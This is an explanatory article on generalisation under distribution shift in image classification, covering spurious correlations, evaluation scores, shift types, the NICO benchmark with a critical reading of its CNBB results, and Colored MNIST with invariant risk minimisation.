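# Generalisation under non-IID data in image classification: building benchmarks and reading their results

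## The i.i.d. assumption and the ways image data break it

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list, for example "cow" or "camel". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a great many adjustable numbers. Researchers fit these numbers to one part of a collection of labelled pictures, the training set, and hold back the rest as a test set. The network's accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly. Researchers usually divide the collection with a random split, shuffling the pictures and putting perhaps 80% in the training set and the rest in the test set.

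Training itself nearly always follows a principle that goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its class and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM picks the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Every image counts equally in this average, and nothing in the formula distinguishes a good reason for a correct answer from a bad one.

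Both training and the random-split test assume that the images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Real uses of classifiers rarely satisfy this assumption. A hospital may buy a new scanner, the seasons may change, or users may upload kinds of pictures that are missing from the training data. Some researchers therefore build benchmarks that deliberately break the assumption to measure how accuracy changes.

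### What the assumption buys

A test score is an estimate. The quantity of interest is the true accuracy $a$, the share of correct answers over the whole distribution, and the test set gives a measured accuracy $\hat a$ on $n$ images. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, bounds the gap with Hoeffding's inequality. In its two-sided form the inequality reads

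$$P(|\hat a - a| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $n$ to 10,000 gives $t = 0.0136$. With 10,000 independent test images, the measured accuracy therefore lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. This margin does not depend on the size of the network or the number of classes, and using four times as many images halves it.

The bound holds for a classifier fixed before anyone looks at the test images. If a researcher tests twenty such classifiers on the same images, the margin that covers all of them at once widens to about 1.8 points, which is still small. Designing a second classifier after seeing the first one's test score is a more serious problem, because information from the test set has then leaked into the design and the simple guarantee no longer applies. Dive into Deep Learning calls this adaptive overfitting.

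Independence makes the margin of error shrink as $n$ grows. Suppose the 10,000 test images are really 1,000 bursts of ten almost identical frames, and the classifier gets each burst entirely right or entirely wrong. The test set then provides only 1,000 independent observations, and the margin is 4.3 points. If a random split also puts some frames of a burst in the training set and others in the test set, the test set contains near-duplicates of training images. The score then overstates accuracy on new scenes, and a larger test set of the same kind will not correct it.

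The assumption of identical distribution determines what $a$ refers to. If the test images come from one distribution and the users' images from another, the interval around the test score may be valid but give the users little information. This mismatch can occur even when every image is drawn independently, and it can be absent when images are heavily dependent, since each frame of a burst, taken by itself, may follow the users' distribution.

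The label "non-i.i.d." does not distinguish dependence between images from differences in distribution. He, Shen and Cui (2019), who introduced the NICO dataset in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, use it for training and test images with different distributions, and their definition does not involve dependence between images. In federated learning, where many phones or hospitals train one model together without pooling their data, "non-IID" usually refers to differences between the participants' data.

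### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels. In its training photos, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach because it has learnt to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

Suppose the 1,000 training photos show 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 50 camels on grass and 450 camels on sand. A context is anything in a photo, other than the class, that could be labelled. Here the context is the background, and each combination of class and context is a group. One classifier uses only the background, labelling every grass photo "cow" and every sand photo "camel". A second uses only the animal's shape and is 85% accurate in every group. The table gives the make-up of three test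 sets, per 1,000 images, and the accuracy of both classifiers on each.

| Test set | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Camels on sand | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 85% |
| Contexts balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 85% |
| Proportions reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 85% |

ERM (with errors as the loss) selects the background classifier because it makes 100 mistakes on the training photos, while the other makes 150. A random split reproduces the training proportions, so it also favours the background classifier. Only the other two test sets show how the two classifiers differ.

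The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore a judgement about where the classifier will be used. Pasture might be a good cue on a single farm that never moves its herd. They also point out that shuffling the data discards the evidence needed to make this judgement. The US standards institute NIST collected handwritten digits from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST, a popular dataset built from those digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar. Finding out which cues are stable from writer to writer requires the unmixed version.

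The toy example overstates the choice, since real networks can use background and shape together, but the same failure occurs in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard network by ERM on photos of waterbirds and landbirds set against water or land. The network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. A network that classifies the exceptions correctly in training has therefore not necessarily learnt to disregard the background, because it may have memorised those images.

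### Scores that weight the images differently

Plain accuracy counts every test image once. Other scores regroup the images first, and each of them answers a slightly different question.

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the per-class accuracies. For the class "camel", precision is the share of the classifier's "camel" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual camels that it finds. The F1 score for each class is $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy in any group.

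On the random split of the toy collection, the background classifier's accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro F1 are all 90%. The two class-based scores don't reveal the failure because the classes are equally common and the classifier has the same error rate on both. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, since it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

The class-based scores earn their keep when one class is rare. Keep the backgrounds as they were within each class, but test on 900 cows and 100 camels. That gives 810 cows on grass, 90 cows on sand, 10 camels on grass and 90 camels on sand. Here is the background classifier beside one that always answers "cow":

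| Score | Background classifier | Always "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Macro F1 | 79% | 47% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% |

Unlike accuracy, balanced accuracy can separate the two. The background classifier's macro F1 fell from 90% to 79%, although the classifier behaves exactly as before within each class. Half of its "camel" predictions are now wrong because there are so many cows to mistake for camels. Macro F1 scores from test sets with different class frequencies are therefore not directly comparable.

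Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on expected accuracy under any re-mixing of the same groups. This follows from the setup of Sagawa and colleagues, who consider every test distribution that mixes the groups in new proportions. The hardest such mixture always consists of a single group. However, the estimate is noisy when a group is small. A random fifth of the toy collection would hold about ten cows on sand, and with ten images the Hoeffding margin is 43 points. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to fall below the true minimum, so small groups make a classifier look worse than it is.

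### Which part of the distribution changes

Let $P(x,y)$ be the joint probability of an image $x$ and a class $y$. As Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, set out, there are two ways to factor it:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The names for the common kinds of shift come from asking which factor changes between training and testing.

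In covariate shift, the distribution of images, $P(x)$, changes, but the probability of each label for a given image, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them.

In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. The test set of 900 cows and 100 camels is an example, because cows as a class look the same as in training but make up a larger share of the images.

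In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same image has a different correct label. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States. A photo of the same bottle would need a different label in a different region.

The terms "covariate shift" and "label shift" are less settled than textbooks suggest. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the opposite of the common meaning. They reserved covariate shift for problems where the features cause the class, and label shift for problems where the class causes the features. Photographs fit either description, because a cow in front of the camera causes the pixels, but an annotator uses the pixels to choose the label. Checking the formula in a paper is therefore safer than relying on the term.

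Any method needs some restriction on how the distribution can shift. If anything may change, the test distribution could contain exactly the training images with all the labels swapped, and no method could prepare for that. Covariate shift and label shift are restrictions that make the problem tractable. Tasche (2026) writes in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that they are arguably still the most popular ones, though critics have found either alone insufficient for common tasks. The two can occur together, as when a new collection has both more cows and more snow. Tasche studies such cases under the condition that the ratio of test to training probability is the product of a factor for the image and a factor for the class.

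Unlabelled test images may not reveal which restriction is correct. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished using the data alone. In the toy example, the choice between them changes the estimated share of camels. Suppose only the background is legible and 70% of a new, unlabelled collection shows sand. Then 75% of the animals are camels under label shift, but 66% are under covariate shift. The images are the same in both cases, so labels are needed to tell which is correct.

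Class imbalance alone is not one of these shifts. If 90% of both the training and test images are cows, and each image is drawn independently from the same distribution, the data are i.i.d. and the accuracy estimate is sound. A label shift occurs when class frequencies differ between training and test data, as in the Dive into Deep Learning example of a classifier trained on 1,000 images of each of 1,000 categories and then deployed where some categories are far more common than others. The same problem arises when the evaluation metric weights the classes differently from the training data. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy a classifier would have if all classes were equally frequent, so training by ERM on imbalanced data and reporting balanced accuracy introduces a label shift.

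### Where spurious correlations fit

In the test set with reversed proportions, cows make up half the images, as in training, so $P(y)$ is unchanged. But the share of cows that stand on grass has dropped from 90% to 10%. This changes $P(x \mid y)$, which rules out label shift.

If pictures of cows on sand are more common in testing than in training, the change is covariate shift, provided the photos are clear. A clear picture of a cow on sand shows a cow with probability 1 in both training and testing, so only the frequency of such pictures changes. Dive into Deep Learning notes more generally that the covariate-shift condition holds whenever the image determines the label, even when the class causes the image.

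If the animals are distant smudges and only the background is legible, a smudge on sand is a camel with probability 90% in training and 10% in the reversed test set. Half of all photos show sand in both sets, so $P(x)$ is unchanged, but $P(y \mid x)$ has flipped. This meets the formal definition of concept shift, even though the meaning of "camel" has not changed.

When the photos show the animals clearly, one classifier can be right on both test sets, so a low score on the reversed set is a fair criticism. When the animals are only smudges, any rule that scores 90% under the training proportions must score 10% under the reversed ones, and the benchmark would penalise models for using the best evidence available. One way to check which case applies is to ask people to name the animals with the background masked.

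Under covariate shift, a researcher can correct ERM by weighting each training image by the ratio of its probability in testing to its probability in training. For the reversed test set, each cow on sand gets a weight of 9 and each cow on grass a weight of 1/9, so the 50 photos on sand count as 450 and the 450 on grass count as 50. If the training set has no cows on sand, the weight is infinite and reweighting can't help. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tabular data, reviews a taxonomy that draws a similar distinction. It uses "correlation shift" for a spurious link that weakens or reverses in testing, and "diversity shift" for test data from a region that training never covered, such as cows in snow.

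### Dataset bias, 2011 and since

Computer vision researchers found these problems in their own datasets. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets and trained a simple linear classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. If all twelve had sampled the same distribution of images, no classifier should have beaten chance, about 8%. Their best classifier reached 39%. Even on cropped images of cars from five of the datasets, accuracy was 61%, against 20% for chance. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

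Larger collections have not made it harder to tell which dataset an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated this test with three web-scale datasets (YFCC, CC and DataComp), and a modern network named the source of 84.7% of unseen images, where guessing gives 33.3%. As a control, they drew several pretend datasets from a single real one, and the network could only memorise individual images and learnt nothing that transferred. We would expect the same result from the real datasets if they were i.i.d. samples from one distribution, so the 84.7% shows that they are not. It does not show how much their differences reduce a classifier's accuracy, since a network could recognise a dataset by traits that are irrelevant to classifying cows or cars.

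Torralba and Efros measured how much performance drops when a classifier is trained on one dataset and tested on others. In finding images that contain a car, average precision (a score for how well a classifier ranks the right images above the rest) was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different datasets. They suspected several causes. Collectors choose certain scenes and photographers favour certain angles, which alters $P(x)$. Labellers also disagree over words such as "lawn" and "grass", which alters $P(y \mid x)$.

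Their results for "person" show that a classifier can transfer poorly and still score higher under shift if the new test images are easier. The classifier trained on PASCAL VOC scored 20.7 on PASCAL's own test images and 48.3 on those of Caltech-101, where people were much easier to find. A classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 99.6 on the same Caltech images, 51 points higher than the PASCAL classifier.

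## Labelling images by context to control the shift: the NICO dataset

The cows and camels were easy to re-mix because every photo had two labels, one for the animal and one for the background. Most datasets have only the first, so a researcher who wants a test set with more cows on sand must first find out which photos show sand. NICO supplies both labels. Yue He and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2019 and published it in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in February 2021. Users can set the size and kind of shift themselves, whereas Torralba and Efros had to take whatever differences existed between the datasets available to them at the time.

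### Building the collection

He et al. first chose ten animal and nine vehicle classes from candidates in MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose objects annotators have outlined and named. To find contexts for each class, they searched YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos, for tags that often occur with the class name. They then combined each class with each of its contexts in a search query, such as "dog on beach", and collected pictures from the web. Finally, people screened the pictures by hand.

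The search query supplies both the class and the context, so nobody has to annotate backgrounds from scratch. Searching this way probably also favours obvious examples, since a search for "dog on beach" is less likely to return a dog with only a sliver of beach behind it.

The result is 19 classes, 188 contexts and about 25,000 images. The figure of 188 counts "dog on snow" and "car on snow" separately, so each context here is a group in the sense of the previous section. Buses and trains have nine contexts each and every other class has ten. The average group holds about 130 images, but the sizes run from 35 (buses beside traffic lights) to 281 (yachts). Three classes show the range of contexts:

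| Class | Contexts |
|---|---|
| Bear | black, brown, white, eating grass, lying, in forest, in water, on ground, on snow, on tree |
| Dog | at home, in cage, in street, in water, on beach, on grass, on snow, eating, lying, running |
| Boat | at wharf, cross bridge, in city, in river, in sunset, on beach, with people, sailboat, wooden, yacht |

Many of the contexts are not backgrounds. The contexts for bears include three coat colours, and those for boats include three types of boat. This matters to anyone who wants to change only the background. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) tried to do this but found that few of the contexts represent distinct environments, so it split the animal photos by their colours instead.

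The contexts also overlap. A white bear lying on snow fits three of the bear's contexts, but the photo appears under only one. If a benchmark holds out "on snow", some snowy photos may stay in the training set under "white" or "lying", in which case the held-out context is not entirely new to the network. He and colleagues listed "orthogonal contexts" among their planned improvements, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) later built a larger benchmark in *NICO++*.

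A third limit is that the classes do not share one list of contexts; for example, only bicycles appear in a velodrome. The table of classes against contexts therefore has gaps, unlike the one in the toy example, and benchmarks that need every class in every domain cannot use NICO as it stands.

### Four recipes for a split

He and colleagues describe four settings, which differ in how a user draws the training and test images from the labelled groups.

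| Setting | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bias | A random sample | Another random sample |
| Proportional bias | All contexts, one of them dominant in each class | All contexts, in different proportions |
| Compositional bias | Only some of each class's contexts | Contexts that include some missing from training |
| Adversarial bias | Certain contexts with other classes, never with the target class | The target class in those contexts |

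Minimum bias is the ordinary random split. The name allows for the small differences that chance leaves between two samples.

The dial for proportional bias is the dominant ratio. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization via Partial Feature Decorrelation*, write it out as

$$\text{dominant ratio} = \frac{N_{\text{dominant}}}{N_{\text{minor}}}$$

where $N_{\text{dominant}}$ is the number of images in the dominant context and $N_{\text{minor}}$ is the average number in each of the others. With ten contexts, a ratio of 5:1 puts 5 of every 14 images, or 36%, in the dominant context. A ratio of 1:5 puts 1 of every 46 there, or 2%. Even 5:1 is thus much milder than the toy collection, where 90% of the cows stood on grass.

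To control compositional bias, He et al. varied the number of training contexts from three to seven and tested on all contexts. They also combined the two ideas in a harsher experiment, where each class had seven contexts in training, one of them dominant, and the test images came only from the other three.

Adversarial bias is the closest setting to the cows and camels with reversed proportions. If the target class is "dog", snow appears behind other animals in training but never behind dogs, while the test set shows dogs on snow. A network that has learnt to treat snow as evidence against "dog" will do worse than one that has learnt nothing about snow. Adding more such contexts makes the setting harsher. He and colleagues measured the size of this shift for four animal classes, but did not use it in any of their four experiments comparing training methods.

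### An index for the size of the shift

To compare these settings on one scale, He and colleagues define the Non-I.I.D. Index (NI). It needs a feature extractor $g$, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. For a class $C$, with training images $X^C_{\text{train}}$ and test images $X^C_{\text{test}}$,

$$\mathrm{NI}(C) = \left\| \frac{\overline{g(X^C_{\text{train}})} - \overline{g(X^C_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma\!\left(g(X^C_{\text{train}} \cup X^C_{\text{test}})\right)} \right\|_2$$

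The bars denote averages over images, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each feature over both sets together. The formula divides the difference between each feature's training and testing averages by that feature's standard deviation, then takes the length of the vector of results.

Suppose the extractor has a single feature, equal to 1 for a green background and 0 otherwise. For the toy cows, its mean is 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the reversed test set, the pooled standard deviation is 0.5, and the NI is 1.6. With two copies of this feature, the NI is 2.3. If the only feature is instead the animal's shape, the NI of the same photos is 0. The index therefore depends on what the extractor responds to and how many features it has, so values from different extractors are not comparable. The formula also compares only means, so it gives 0 when a feature varies more in testing but keeps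 the same mean.

As a check, He and colleagues compared the NI of ImageNet classes with each class's test error. The two correlated at $r = 0.95$, so the network tended to make more errors on classes with larger shifts. On NICO, the NI rose from the minimum-bias setting to the adversarial one and was well above its level on ImageNet.

The absolute values need care, because the index is not 0 when there is no shift. Two random samples never have exactly the same averages. With $p$ features, $n$ training images and $m$ test images of a class, chance alone gives an NI of about

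$$\sqrt{p\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

An extractor with 2,048 features would give an NI of about 3.6 for 800 training and 200 test images. He and colleagues report an NI of 3.81 to 3.93 in their random-split experiment, which had about that many images per class. In the harshest experiment for which they report accuracy, the NI was 4.44 to 4.90. A random split would therefore also produce most of this higher NI, and that baseline rises when a split has fewer images.

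### What a plain network scored

The reference model is a small convolutional network with five layers of learnt local filters. It takes images of 64 by 64 pixels and starts from random weights. Training from scratch keeps the held-out contexts out of training, whereas pretraining on ImageNet may already include many images of dogs on snow, but it also keeps the scores low. On random splits with 8,000 training and 2,000 test images, the network scored 49.6% on animals and 63.0% on vehicles.

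For the proportional experiment, He and colleagues trained on animal images at a dominant ratio of 5:1 and changed the ratio only in the test set.

| Dominant ratio in testing | 4:1 | 3:1 | 2:1 | 1:1 | 1:5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test images in the dominant context | 31% | 25% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 43.23% | 42.50% | 41.46% | 37.80% | 37.17% |

Accuracy falls by 6 points as the test proportions move away from those in training. Guo and colleagues later found the same pattern with other models. When the test ratio went from 5:1 to 1:5, the accuracy of their own method fell from 50.87% to 41.31%, and that of an earlier method they re-ran fell from 43.72% to 35.66%.

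This test only changes the proportions of the same groups, so a weighted average of two accuracies, about 58% on images in the dominant contexts and 37% on the rest, reproduces all five scores in the row to within about a point. The network may do better in the dominant contexts because it has learnt a spurious correlation between each class and its dominant context. Or it may simply recognise cows on grass better because it has seen five times as many of them. The overall scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

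In the harsher experiment on vehicles, the test images always come from three unseen contexts, and the ratio varies in training.

| Dominant ratio in training | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 | 4:1 | 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen contexts | 37.07% | 35.20% | 34.53% | 34.13% | 33.73% |

A network trained on equal numbers of images from each of its seven contexts scores 3.3 points higher on new contexts than a network trained mostly on one. This suggests that variety in training helps with contexts absent from the training data.

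However, the amount of training data may also have changed. Only the proportional experiment clearly keeps it fixed, because there only the test set changes. The description of the unseen-context experiment specifies contexts and ratios but not the number of images. With 130 images in each of seven contexts, a class has 910 training images at 1:1. Reaching 5:1 with the same images means keeping all 130 from one context and only 26 from each of the other six, which leaves 286. Unless He and colleagues cut every training set to the same size, the network trained at 5:1 had less than a third as many images as the one trained at 1:1. Guo and colleagues describe a sampling procedure that shrinks the training set in this way, in which they draw images at the chosen ratio until one side runs out.

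The same doubt applies to the compositional experiment. Accuracy on vehicles rose from 40.61% with three training contexts to 44.03% with seven, but the runs with more contexts may also have had more training images.

Comparisons between experiments are riskier still. At a test ratio of 4:1, the animal photos are distributed almost as they were in training, but the network scores 43.23%, more than 6 points below the 49.6% it scores on the random split. Such a small shift can hardly explain a drop that large, and a smaller training set is the more likely cause. Subtracting 37.17% from 49.6% to measure the effect of context would count this drop as part of that effect.

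Scores on NICO are also not comparable between papers, because users have drawn their own splits. In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) trained a larger network from scratch, with eight contexts per class in training and two in testing, and it scored 51.71%. The network, the contexts and the ratio all differ from those of the original experiments.

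### CNBB: reweighting each batch

Along with the data, He and colleagues proposed a training method called ConvNet with Batch Balancing (CNBB). It is meant for cases where nobody knows how the test distribution will differ, and it does not use the context labels in training. CNBB weights each training image to remove the correlation between features that usually occur together, such as an animal's shape and its background.

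The method comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates effects from data without an experiment. Suppose mostly young patients take a drug. Comparing them with patients who did not take it mixes up the effect of the drug (the treatment) with the effect of age (a confounder). Statisticians can weight the patients so that both groups have the same age distribution. Shen, Cui and colleagues applied this idea to classification in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias* (2017). They treated each feature in turn as the treatment and all the others as confounders. Finding a separate set of weights for every feature would take too much computation, so they looked for one set that comes as close as possible to balancing the confounders for all features.

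Their method works on fixed, binary features and on the whole training set at once. A neural network's features are continuous and change during training, and the network processes images in small batches. CNBB adapts the method in four steps, which it repeats for every batch.

First, the network computes 50 features for each image, every one between −1 and 1. A quantisation loss pushes these values towards the two ends, so that each feature is nearly binary:

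$$L_q = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \| g(x_i) \|_2^2$$

Second, the method records which features are on in each image, setting $I_{ij} = 1$ if feature $j$ is on in image $i$ and $I_{ij} = 0$ if it is off.

Third, it searches for weights $W_i$, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, that minimise

$$L_b = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \left\| \frac{\sum_i W_i I_{ij}\, g_{-j}(x_i)}{\sum_i W_i I_{ij}} - \frac{\sum_i W_i (1 - I_{ij})\, g_{-j}(x_i)}{\sum_i W_i (1 - I_{ij})} \right\|_2^2 + \alpha \| W \|_2^2$$

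$g_{-j}$ stands for all features except feature $j$. The first fraction is their weighted average over the images where feature $j$ is on, and the second is their weighted average over the images where it is off. When the two are equal for every $j$, the weighted average of each feature no longer depends on whether any other feature is on.

Fourth, the method holds the weights fixed and updates the network with a weighted classification loss plus $\lambda L_q$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the quantisation. Then it draws a new batch and starts again with new weights.

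For example, a batch of 20 photos in the toy proportions has nine cows on grass, one cow on sand, one camel on grass and nine camels on sand. One feature represents the cow's shape and another represents green. Before weighting, the green feature is on in 90% of the cow photos and 10% of the camel photos. If the cow on sand and the camel on grass each get a weight of 1/4 and every other photo gets 1/36, the green feature is on in half of each class by weight. The background classifier then scores 50% on the weighted batch and no longer has an advantage over the shape classifier.

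However, two photos now carry half of the total weight, and the batch has an effective sample size of only $1/\sum_i W_i^2 = 7.2$ equally weighted images. The term with $\alpha$ limits this concentration. With $\alpha = 0$, a few images can dominate, while a very large $\alpha$ makes the weights uniform and CNBB nearly the same as ordinary training. No reweighting can help if a batch contains no cow on sand and no camel on grass.

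CNBB also learns its weights without the class labels, whereas Shen and colleagues fitted the weights and the classifier together. The weights therefore don't distinguish harmful links from useful ones, and reduce the link between horns and hooves as much as the link between cows and grass. Guo and colleagues similarly object that another reweighting method removes correlations between all features, regardless of possible causal connections among them.

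Zhang and colleagues, whose team includes all three of NICO's creators, later developed StableNet, which also weights images to make features independent but keeps features from earlier batches in memory. When they switched the memory off on NICO, so that the weights were learned from each batch alone, as in CNBB, the results varied noticeably more. They also tried CNBB with ResNet-18, a widely used network, but could not get reasonable results. They blamed the quantisation loss for significantly harming ResNet and left CNBB out of their comparison.

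Anyone who reimplements CNBB from the paper should check a sign. The printed objective for the fourth step is

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln\!\left(f(g(x_i)) \cdot y_i\right) + \lambda L_q$$

where $f(g(x_i)) \cdot y_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If this probability is 0.9, the logarithm is −0.11, and if it is 0.1, the logarithm is −2.30. Minimising the sum as printed would thus reward the network for being wrong. The first sum needs a minus sign in front, as in the usual cross-entropy loss. The minus sign in $L_q$ is correct, because minimising $L_q$ should make the features larger. The corresponding loss of Shen and colleagues has the right sign too. The slip is almost certainly confined to the page, since a network trained on the printed formula could not have reached accuracies of 35% to 50% with nine or ten classes.

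### Does CNBB gain more when the shift is larger?

He and colleagues compared CNBB with the plain network and with a version that uses batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values within each batch. They conclude that the gain from CNBB grows with the distance between training and test images. The average gains over the plain network support this. They were 0.33 points on the random split, 1.22 in both the proportional and compositional experiments, and 1.49 in the experiment with unseen contexts and a dominant one. The paper describes these as gains over the best baseline, but the figures match the gains over the plain network. Against the better of the two baselines in each column, the average gains also rise, and are about 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5 in the same order.

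These averages mix several changes, however. The first two experiments use animals and the last two use vehicles, and the training sets probably differ in size. The comparisons inside each experiment are cleaner. Here are the gains over the plain network in percentage points, with the smallest shift on the left:

| Experiment | Smallest shift | | | | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (test ratio 4:1 to 1:5) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
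| Compositional (seven to three training contexts) | 1.13 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Unseen contexts (training ratio 1:1 to 5:1) | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.29 |

In the proportional experiment the gain roughly doubles, consistent with the claim. In the unseen-context experiment, the harshest of the three, it falls from 1.91 to 1.29 as the dominant context's share grows. The gain in the compositional experiment also ends lower than it began. Because the gain ends lower in two of the three experiments, the results do not support a general rule.

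All of these differences are small compared with the sampling error. On 2,000 independent test images, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of that size has a 95% margin of about 3 points. CNBB and the plain network were tested on the same images, which reduces the margin because images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If $d$ is the share of images that exactly one of the two networks gets right, the standard error of a small gain on $n$ images is close to $\sqrt{d/n}$. On 2,000 images, the 95% margin is 2.0 points if $d$ is 20% and 1.4 points if $d$ is 10%. The paper does not report $d$. Two networks with 40% accuracy and unrelated errors would have a $d$ of 48%, so a $d$ of 20% would mean that their errors overlap a good deal.

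By this standard, the gain of 0.33 points on the random split, about seven images out of 2,000, is indistinguishable from zero. A gain of 1.9 points is borderline. The change from 1.91 to 1.29 is far too small to interpret.

The true margins are probably wider, because only the random-split experiment has a test set of 2,000 images. He and colleagues don't give the other sizes where they describe these experiments, but we can estimate them from the reported percentages. In the unseen-context experiment, all ten scores of the two baselines match, after rounding, a whole number of correct answers out of 750, which would be very unlikely unless the test set had 750 images. The same method suggests 1,758 images for the compositional experiment and 460 to 650 for the proportional one. On 750 images, with $d$ at 20%, the margin for a gain is 3.2 points, which is larger than any gain in the table.

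These margins account only for the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from a different random seed also changes its score, and He and colleagues report average accuracies without the number of runs or the spread between them. They plot test accuracy for nine values of $\alpha$, and their description of the experiments mentions no separate validation images for choosing among them. If they chose by test accuracy, CNBB had several attempts at each test set, and part of its lead is due to chance.

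CNBB beat the plain network in all 16 comparisons. This is stronger evidence than any single gain but weaker than 16 independent wins, because the comparisons within an experiment share training or test images. CNBB therefore plausibly has a small average benefit over the plain network. Showing that this benefit grows with the shift would require repeated training runs, equal training-set sizes and test sets several times larger.

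## Making a class coincide with its background in training and not in testing

In He and colleagues' experiments on NICO, the dominant context never accounted for more than about half of a class's training photos. Their adversarial setting is harsher, but the web search limits the size of each group. Researchers who want a stronger link between a class and its context usually create one artificially.

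The designer first chooses a nuisance feature, a visible property such as colour or background that should have no bearing on the label. The designer then sets how often the nuisance agrees with the class, measured as the share of images in which it points to the correct label. High agreement in training and much lower agreement in testing will expose networks that rely on the nuisance. The rare groups, where the nuisance points to the wrong label, also need enough test images for a stable score.

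### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues planted a correlation in the handwritten digits of MNIST. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and digits 5 to 9 as class 1, then flipped 25% of these labels at random. Next they coloured each digit red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour in 20% of the images in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Two simple rules would score as follows:

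| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Training average | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Using both cues does not help. In the pooled training data, the odds that colour indicates the correct label are 85 to 15, and the odds for shape are 75 to 25. When the two cues disagree, the odds favour colour by 1.9 to 1. The best classifier for the training data therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates, and shape changes only the confidence of the prediction.

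ERM learned nearly this rule, scoring 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. No rule can be expected to beat 85% on fresh images from the training domains, so the extra 2.4 points probably come from memorised images. A network would get the test score if it classified by shape on about one in nine of the images where the cues conflict.

This result depends on the flipped labels, which make colour better evidence than shape in training, as the background was for the distant smudges in the cow and camel example. Without the flips, shape would predict every label correctly, and ERM could minimise training error by using it. Colour must also agree with the label in no more than 75% of test images. Above that level, colour would still predict the label better than shape in testing, and the benchmark would be misspecified because it would reward reliance on colour.

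### Using the difference between training domains

The only sign in training that colour is unreliable is that its agreement changes from 80% to 90% between the two domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, uses this difference. It looks for features $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training domain $e$ at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

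$R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$. If $\Phi$ keeps only colour, the best classifier should be 80% confident in the first domain and 90% confident in the second, so no single $w$ is best in both. If $\Phi$ keeps only shape, the right confidence is 75% in both. This works only if the loss depends on confidence, because if the classifier used colour to output only a label, "red means 1" would be the best rule in both domains.

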